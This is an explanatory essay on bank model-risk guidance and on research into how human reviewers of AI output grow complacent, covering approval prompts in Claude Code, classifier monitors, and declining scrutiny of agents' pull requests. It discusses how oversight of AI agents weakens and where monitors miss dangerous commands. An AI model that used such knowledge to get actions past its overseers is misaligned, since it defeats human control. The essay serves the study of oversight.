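*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its own risk management. The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

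For those models, the new guidance is looser. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance no longer calls for an annual review, and the timing of validation now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. SR 11-7 said validators should generally be separate from developers and users. Under SR 26-2, validators still need enough independence to be objective, but the agencies give more weight to the rigor of the review than to the reviewers' position in the organization.

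Validating a model when it changes, instead of on a fixed schedule, would suit a language model that a vendor updates several times a year, so it is a little odd that the guidance leaves such models out. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complained that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative ones.

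Without waiting for an answer, supervisors had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cited Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, many of which are presumably too small for SR 26-2 to matter much. In September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter as saying that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

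On November 4 the OCC filled part of the gap for the banks it supervises with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that covers generative AI and agents in lending, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. Following a recent executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). On this view, the bank's payment system would move to a higher tier as soon as it could release money, even if the model stayed the same.

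Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Knight's senior staff were watching their router, but their screen had no limits and no link to the orders, so they had little practical ability to stop it.

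Under the framework, banks may also adapt the scope and frequency of validation to a system's nondeterminism and to how often the vendor updates it. They may set alarm thresholds based on how much they expect results to vary, and watch for rare events that could do serious harm as well as changes in the average.

Setting such a threshold means trading false alarms against slower detection. Suppose the payment system gets 1 percent of forms wrong, the bank handles 300 forms a week, and someone counts the errors correctly. The bank should expect about three errors a week, but chance alone will produce six or more in about one week out of twelve. An alarm set at six would therefore send staff looking for a nonexistent fault about four times a year. An alarm set at eight would go off by chance only about once every year and a half, but if a vendor's update doubled the error rate, the bank would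 take four weeks on average to notice.

The framework often uses the words "may" and "could", and Morrison Foerster points out that it creates no enforceable requirements. A bank that ignores it should still expect questions from its examiners. The OCC also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the document and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". It doesn't name that person, so the disclosure falls short of the sign-off that the bank's own payments need.

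### Overrides in lending

A loan officer will sometimes think the bank's lending model is wrong about a particular customer, even if the model has been well validated. An override is a decision to ignore, alter or reverse the model's recommendation. Bankers call it a low-side override when the officer lends to someone who scores below the cut-off, and a high-side override when the officer refuses someone who scores above it.

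Under SR 11-7, banks were to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track the results. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered it a likely sign that a model needed revision if overrides were frequent or consistently led to better results than the model. They gave no similar warning about a low override rate, which could mean that the model is good or that officers have stopped checking its output.

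A bank can judge a low-side override by whether the customer repays, but a high-side override produces no loan, so the bank never learns whether the officer was right. An experiment can avoid this problem by comparing everyone served by lenders who have discretion with everyone served by lenders who don't.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with a company that supplies credit scores. The lenders were businesses that sold to their customers on credit and used the company's scores to make monthly credit decisions. The researchers and the company added a slider to the scoring platform that let lenders adjust the score to reflect their own judgment, and gave it to a randomly chosen half of them. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that lenders with the slider departed from the recommended credit lines. Afterwards, their customers'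 late payments fell by more, and their customers' orders were larger, than in the group without it. The slides for another lending study, *Rise of the Machines*, describe the gain from discretion as incremental, so the gain does not prove that people generally beat the model.

The other study, *Rise of the Machines*, points the opposite way. In its randomized experiment in car lending, an algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent higher profits than those approved through the human process and had 6.8 percent lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. This casts doubt on the common policy of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to people.

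The two results are compatible because the people had different jobs. Costello and colleagues' lenders adjusted a machine's score, whereas the car lender's staff did the underwriting in place of the algorithm. Incentives probably also matter. The algorithm's advantage was larger around cut-offs where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. SR 11-7 likewise warned that people are less likely to challenge a model when its result benefits them. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans has more reason to challenge the model's refusals than its approvals.

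In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI recommendations achieved when a decision used more "soft" information, which is hard to put in a database, such as an impression of the owner. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

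Management can influence how loan officers use their discretion. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. A bank worried about favoritism could instead discourage overrides by requiring written reasons or a second approval, or by capping the share of decisions an officer may override. But an officer who reaches a monthly cap has to let any further bad recommendations stand until the next month. All three measures also reduce the number of overrides without improving the model, so the bank loses some of the evidence it would use to notice that the model is failing.

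### Money-laundering alerts

Bank analysts reject most of the alerts they get from software that looks for money laundering. The software flags unusual patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just below the amount that a bank must report. An analyst looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or escalates it, which may lead to a report to the authorities. Most alerts are false because banks can face heavy penalties for missing a real case, so they set the software to flag a great deal.

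Suppose 950 of every 1,000 alerts are false. A careful analyst who escalates 40 of the 50 real cases and 30 of the false ones is right on 96 percent of the alerts. Someone who closes every alert unread is right on 95 percent. Their accuracy is almost the same, though the first analyst finds 40 real cases and the second finds none. The rate at which analysts close alerts is also a poor measure of the software. Analysts disagree with it so often mostly because of the decision to flag so much, although by SR 11-7's reasoning such frequent disagreement would suggest that the model needed replacing.

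Banks also get little feedback on these decisions. A bad loan usually shows up in missed payments, but a bank may never learn that an alert closed as innocent involved laundered money. It can have a second analyst reread some of the closed alerts. Rereading a random sample of 100 would turn up about five real cases for the analyst who closes everything, but only about one for the careful analyst. This would expose someone who had stopped reading the alerts, but detecting a small decline in care would require rereading far more of them.

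SR 26-2 replaced supervisors' separate 2021 statement on managing model risk in these systems, and an accompanying OCC bulletin (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. One alert can now pass through three kinds of software with different status under SR 26-2. A fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above a certain amount is not a model, because it is not based on statistical theory. A statistical score that ranks the alerts by risk is a model. A language model that reads the alert and drafts the reasons for closing it is outside the guidance, although it may influence the analyst more than the rule or the score.

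### Whether override rates have changed

There is little public evidence on whether people in finance override models less than they used to. The lending experiments compare groups of lenders or methods of underwriting, and were not designed to follow the same officers over many years. But the human role doesn't always shrink. According to the slides for Chen and colleagues' study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all of the Chinese lender's decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions again, with AI recommendations.

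Even a long series of override rates would be hard to interpret without a count of the model's wrong recommendations. When the model improves, officers have less to override, which can hide a fall in the share of errors they catch. The approval rate for payment forms has the same problem.

Large US banks probably hold the records for such a study, since for fifteen years SR 11-7 called on them to track overrides and their results. But the banks had no duty to publish those records, and the monitoring section of SR 26-2 no longer mentions overrides.

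## How a reviewer's attention and trust change with repeated use

Psychologists who study checking put the errors in themselves, so they know how many there are. Their experiments began with flight simulators and now include coding agents. In most of these experiments, people check a system less once it seems reliable, sometimes within half an hour.

### Complacency and automation bias

Suppose the bank's AI system compares each account number with the supplier's file and flags any mismatch. The second employee has to catch the mismatches that the system misses, and answers customers' calls in between. After a few weeks without apparent problems, the employee may be working as hard as ever, but spends more time on the calls and checks fewer forms. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants, so this is complacency if the system still misses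 enough mismatches to justify checking more forms.

Some reduction in checking is sensible. If a check costs €2 of the employee's time and an uncaught error costs €200 to fix, checking saves money only when more than one form in 100 is wrong. If an uncaught error costs €40,000, checking saves money when more than one form in 20,000 is wrong.

Automation bias means relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Even an employee with no calls to answer can read "account number matches" and not open the file to check it. Psychologists call it a commission error when someone acts on wrong advice, and an omission error when someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

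In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers prepared in advance and attributed to an invented language model. Half of the answers linked to sources, which were mostly accurate, but 189 people never clicked a link. When the model's answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't.

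People often judge AI output by cues that are quicker to read than the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which people took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some people,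 either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33 percent of its failures, while people whose automation alternated in reliability caught 82 percent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, so the other tasks must have taken their attention. The 33 percent also includes people whose automation had constantly low reliability, which suggests that people can stop watching a system even when it isn't good.

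Most real automation fails less often than this. In a 1996 follow-up, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a session. People who had other tasks missed the failure far more often than people who only monitored, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research up to that point, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. A bank that responds to a missed error by telling the second employee to be more careful, or by adding a third employee who reads the same screen, shouldn't expect much improvement.

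### Why varying output may not keep reviewers alert

In the 1993 experiment, people stayed alert when the automation was inconsistent, but the same may not be true of people who review a language model's work. The automation in the experiment alternated between ten minutes of worse performance and ten minutes of better performance, so people had time to notice a bad spell. A language model can get any form wrong, while its average error rate stays about the same until someone changes the model, the prompt or the documents. If the average is 5 percent and the employee reviews 60 forms a day, there will be about three errors a day, but some days will have one and others six, with no pattern to learn.

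This is closer to what the people with constant automation experienced, since their routine also missed some malfunctions and caught others at a steady overall rate. Variation from one output to the next therefore probably does little to keep reviewers alert, though this is an inference, because Parasuraman and colleagues did not test that kind of variation.

Reviewers also rarely see the variation. The bank's system produces one form for each email, so no one sees the other forms it might have produced. Several recent experiments have tested what happens when people do see inconsistency, with mixed results.

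In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted most of them. The comparison is a little shaky because only three explanations contained contradictions, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

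Differences between runs had a larger effect in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025). The researchers asked three models to describe each image three times, and gave 15 blind and low-vision people a summary of where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed. The participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description, and rated the models as less reliable. They couldn't check the image themselves, so the disagreements were more useful to them than to a bank employee who can open the supplier's file.

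Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, found no significant effect from showing 19 people ten answers from GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Some participants treated agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy, but answers that agree can still be wrong. In one set of answers to a riddle about who has an elder brother, eight of the ten began by naming the wrong woman. Another participant saw differing answers to a question about the lightbulb and concluded that the model was "really knowledgeable."

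Both studies were small, but the way they presented disagreements between answers may explain the results. Participants in the first saw the disagreements stated outright, whereas those in the second had to find them by reading ten full answers, at best with the similarities highlighted in color. A reviewer with 60 forms to get through is unlikely to read ten versions of each.

### Learning how reliable a system is

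The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task justifies. A reviewer with calibrated trust checks less reliable systems more closely and adjusts when a system changes.

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalyzed experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability changed without warning, in one condition from 90 percent to 30 percent and back. The students' estimates followed these changes with a lag and never quite reached the true level. The most recent result strongly influenced their estimates.

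One of the simpler models that the researchers considered, the delta rule, describes this kind of learning with a single formula:

new estimate = old estimate + *r* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how much the latest result counts. Suppose a bank employee learns this way with *r* at 0.1, and the AI system gets 1 percent of forms wrong. An error lowers the employee's estimate from nearly 100 percent to 90 percent, and it takes 22 correct forms in a row to bring it back above the true figure of 99 percent. Any 22 forms have an 80 percent chance (0.99^22) of containing no error, so the employee overestimates the system about four fifths of the time. Just after an error, the employee underestimates it, sometimes by a lot.

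This assumes that the employee finds out about every error, as the students did. At the bank, a wrong form that the employee approves looks like a correct one until a supplier complains. An employee who catches half of the errors will see only half as many as the system makes, and may reasonably decide to check less. They will then catch fewer errors, and their next estimate of the system's reliability will be higher still. Experiments that reveal the right answer every time can't produce this loop, so they may understate how far trust drifts in ordinary work.

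Explaining a system's reasoning only partly corrects how much people trust it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), 193 people chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions, with advice that was 65 percent reliable for some and 90 percent for others. Some people also saw how the system had calculated its scores, which stopped them from rejecting good advice from the less reliable system. But they still accepted more bad advice from the more reliable system than from the less reliable one, presumably because people who have stopped checking the advice don't read the calculation either.

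### When errors become rare

People searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent.

The effect also occurs among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers in normal work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent in the session, where half the cases had it.

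People miss rare targets partly because they get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do it too quickly, and partly because their minds drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10 percent and 50 percent of displays contained a target, and traced most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention. These misses are also hard to prevent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one research group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

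Comparing a payment form with an email is not quite the same as searching an image, but a bank employee will probably also catch a smaller share of errors as the AI system improves and errors become rarer. The bank is usually still better off, because fewer bad payments go out even at the lower catch rate. The low-prevalence effect is mainly a problem for a firm that relies on the reviewer to stop a rare but disastrous error.

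A better system can produce worse results, though, once people respond to it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, and the loss of effort can outweigh the improvement. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each, with AI recommendations of varying quality for a random subset. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically.

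The experiment became well known through Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy, careless and less skilled in their own judgment. Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters had to judge applicants' math ability. The scores came from an international test of adult skills and weren't obvious from the applications. This makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. A bank employee who makes the effort can find out whether an account number is right, but a recruiter who rereads a resume may still have little idea of the applicant's math score. Also, 44 resumes are too few to show that anyone lost a skill.

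### After a visible error

Older research on forecasting suggests that people can also trust a system too little. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. The researchers' explanation was that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

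Later work narrowed the finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The slider in the trade-credit experiment gave lenders roughly this ability. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's. They also complained that others had cited the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it was about the effect of seeing one make a mistake.

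Language models make plenty of visible mistakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how such errors had affected their trust. 49 percent said that it hadn't changed, 20 percent that it had fallen slightly and 31 percent that it had fallen a lot. The answers are self-reported, and someone whose trust hasn't changed may have been careful from the start.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people did after a coding agent made an error. Thirty-six participants each completed six Python tasks with the agent. It wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and code that passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent), even though the instructions warned them that the checks covered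 only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 1 of 11 result comes from just six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern holds up, a visible failure will make reviewers more careful, but only until about the next task the system gets right.

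Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect. In 79 percent of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Those who knew Python better did better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. A manager judging the quality of a review would therefore learn more from how long it took than from asking the reviewer, though part of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect.

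### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

The largest recent experiment concerns the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user to approve a command before running it. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, which proves little by itself because most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the company that ran the test replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

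Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and did equally well at any point in a session.

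Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. The fall between them looks like complacency developing within a single session, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the command's timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been those who clicked fastest. The decline also explains only a small part of the poor result, because 83 percent would still have approved the command if every tester had done as well as the early ones.

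The testers had little reason to care, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, and many may have assumed they were being judged on finishing the coding task. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably do better than 13.6 percent, though it is hard to say by how much.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. On August 14, a week after it published the result, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and it advertises the mode partly by saying that people get more done with fewer interruptions. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment, so the comparison is incomplete: a tester who blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic still recommends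 that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The published counts also show that the testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers blocked about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, which suggests that both tended to miss the same commands. In practice the second check might be weaker still. People who saw only what the classifier had passed would see dangerous commands about a ninth as often, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they would miss a larger share of them.

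## What months of software review records show

Software teams keep records that can partly show what happens to reviewers over months of ordinary work. Most experiments on reviewers can't show this because they last only an hour or two.

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every line to be added or deleted. A reviewer can approve it, request changes, or only leave comments, some attached to particular lines. The programmer may then revise the proposal, and the reviewer looks again. Finally, somebody merges it, which makes the change part of the program. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, records who reviewed what, when and with what result, whereas the bank's payment system may record only that the second employee clicked "approve". Anyone can read GitHub's records for public projects. If a merged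 change turns out to be faulty, the repair usually leaves a record too.

AI agents now also open pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed 239 software practitioners, describes agents' pull requests that have polished descriptions and generated tests but leave reviewers unsure about unusual cases and about who will maintain the code.

The records are easy to misread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that comments from automated tools can inflate the apparent effort of human reviewers. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public projects. They found no recorded review for 61 percent and only reviews by other AI systems for another 23 percent. The lack of a recorded human review doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a maintainer can read a change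 and merge it without comment.

People neglected human code in this way about as often as AI code. In projects with both, they took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' requests and 31 percent of the human ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI system, compared with under 2 percent on human code. Someone who tells an AI system to fix a failing test may have read the code carefully or not at all.

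### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset to follow 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents between January and July 2025. The agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, were versions that are now well out of date. The researchers sorted the 11,429 reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into ten parts, or deciles.

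Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the time in the first decile and 42.4 percent in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent of reviews, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from the opening of an agent's request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of reviewers' records to 13.5 hours in the second.

In the first decile, 28 percent of reviews approved the change and about 61 percent only left comments. Many of the changes that drew comments presumably got approval later. A reviewer who comments twice on a change and then approves it has an approval rate of 33 percent, while one who comments only once before approving has a rate of 50 percent. Part of the rise may therefore come from changes going through fewer rounds of comments, perhaps because reviewers asked for less or because the code needed less.

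The rise of 14.5 percentage points in the approval rate compares the two ends of the record. Between the first and second halves, the rate rose less, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving and 28 percent became less so. But the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so one extra approval moved that person's rate for half the period by about 12 points. The data are therefore much better evidence about the group than about any individual.

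In the same projects, the approval rate for human code fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while the rate for agents' code rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July. This is decent evidence that reviewers did not become more lenient in general. The two trends could also come from a change in who did which work. If developers gave agents more of the easy changes and kept the hard ones, approval of agents' code would rise and approval of human code would fall, even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. The median size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because short changes can be difficult.

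### Three explanations

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good and come to trust it. They may have had too much to review, so changes waited in a queue and were eventually approved. Or they may have stopped checking carefully after approving many changes without trouble, which the researchers call reflexive habituation. The researchers favor habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

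I think that argument is weaker than it looks.

An approval often needs no comments, while a review that withholds approval usually contains some. The share of reviews without approval fell by a fifth, from 72.1 to 57.6 percent, close to the 22 percent drop in comments. If every comment on a line had come with a review that withheld approval, there would have been 1.40 comments per such review at the start and 1.37 at the end. The fall in comments may therefore largely reflect the rise in approvals rather than a separate change. Comments would fall in the same way whether reviewers had stopped looking or had found less to object to.

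The longer waits don't measure reading time either, because they include the time a change spent in the queue. A reviewer could open a change after 13 hours and read it for five minutes or fifty minutes.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it uses the same data as the first study and shares two authors with it. It confirmed the rise in approvals and described it as small. It also tested whether reviewers' comments had become less informative, for example by mentioning fewer specific pieces of code or asking for fewer specific actions. None of its four measures declined steadily, and the average comment stayed between 16 and 20 words long. This is some evidence that reviewers had not stopped reading, although someone could skim most changes and still comment properly on the few that look wrong.

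The main gap in both studies is that neither measured whether the code was correct. The agents were updated during 2025, so their code may simply have improved. Yu, Liu and Zhang say the cleanest test would be the rate of defects found after merging, but the dataset doesn't include it.

### Why approval rates can't settle the matter

An approval rate depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are flawed, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the false-objection rate, which is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops. The reviewer approves the sound outputs that escape a false objection and the flawed ones that escape detection:

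approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*)

The last part, *p*(1 − *c*), is the share of all outputs that are flawed but still approved. Suppose 20 percent of the forms at the bank are flawed, and the second employee catches 80 percent of those and wrongly stops 5 percent of the sound ones. The approval rate is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 80 percent. The table shows what happens when the flawed share or the catch rate changes and the false-objection rate stays at 5 percent.

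| | Flawed share | Catch rate | Approval rate | Escaped errors, as a share of all outputs | Flawed share of approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 80% | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| The system improves | 10% | 80% | 87.5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| The reviewer catches less | 20% | 42.5% | 87.5% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Both happen | 10% | 60% | 89.5% | 4% | 4.5% |

A manager who sees the approval rate rise from 80 to 87.5 percent can't tell whether the second row or the third applies, although nearly six times as many errors get through in the third. A reviewer's approval rate can also rise because they make fewer false objections. If the employee stopped objecting to sound forms, the approval rate would rise to 84 percent and no more errors would get through. New reviewers of agents' code may well start with objections of this kind and drop them as they learn how the agents write.

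### A test that separates erosion from calibration

To tell these cases apart, a firm has to estimate the catch rate by counting both the flaws reviewers caught and the ones they missed. Someone other than the reviewer first checks which objections were about real flaws. The firm then looks for flaws among the approved outputs, either by having an expert re-examine a random sample or by waiting for defects to appear. If the expert re-examines 200 approved forms, about 5 should be flawed in the case shown in the table's second row, and about 26 in the case shown in the third.

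Waiting for defects to appear takes less work, but it makes recent work look better than it is, because the newest changes have had the least time to fail. A fair comparison counts the defects that appear within a fixed period, such as 90 days after approval. It also uses changes of similar difficulty, since a reviewer who moves from simple changes to complicated ones may catch a smaller share of defects without becoming less careful.

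A fall in the catch rate isn't erosion if mistakes now do less harm or another check catches them. The way reviewers respond when an update makes the system worse is also a sign of whether review has eroded. Reviewers with calibrated trust look harder once they have had a chance to notice the change, and catch more of the errors, while those who approve by habit keep approving at the same rate.

### Company records of review and defects

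No public dataset allows the whole test, but some companies have records of both review and later repairs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

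The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Approvals without comment stayed at about half. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the number that got a human comment rose by about two thirds even though the percentage fell. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Individual reviewers therefore seem to have commented about as much as before, and the extra code mostly went through with less human attention.

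Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of pull requests, though they should have risen if the thinner review had let through many more flaws. In the two weeks after AI-written code was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same collection of code. The researchers read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects, service failures and long-term maintenance problems.

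Reverts would also stay flat if the system made half as many errors and the reviewer caught fewer of them, as in the last row of the table. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people no longer did. In that case, human review shrank without weakening oversight, at least for flaws that lead to a quick repair.

Reviewers at this company gave AI-written code at least as much scrutiny as other code. After the goal was set, AI-labeled changes received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

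*The AI code quality mirage* (2026), from the software vendor Faros, uses records from 22,000 developers and associates deeper use of AI with 76.3 percent more merges without review and 43.9 percent more bugs per pull request. But the average pull request also grew by 71.8 percent, so bugs may have fallen by about 16 percent relative to the amount of code.

Production incidents don't rise in step with unreviewed merges either. In Faros's previous dataset, unreviewed merges rose by 31.3 percent and production incidents per pull request by 242.7 percent. In the latest one, the rise in unreviewed merges was more than twice as large, but incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5 percent. If missing reviews were the main cause of incidents, one would expect the two to move together. Faros sells tools for measuring and managing software development work, and its figures are correlations.

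### How people supervise Claude Code

Pull requests record reviews of finished work, but users can also supervise a coding agent while it works. Anthropic has published figures on how Claude Code users do this. When Anthropic gathered the figures, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops, and people with about ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, compared with around 9 percent for experienced users.

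Anthropic thinks experienced users change how they oversee the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. As alternative explanations, it mentions that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default setting they never liked.

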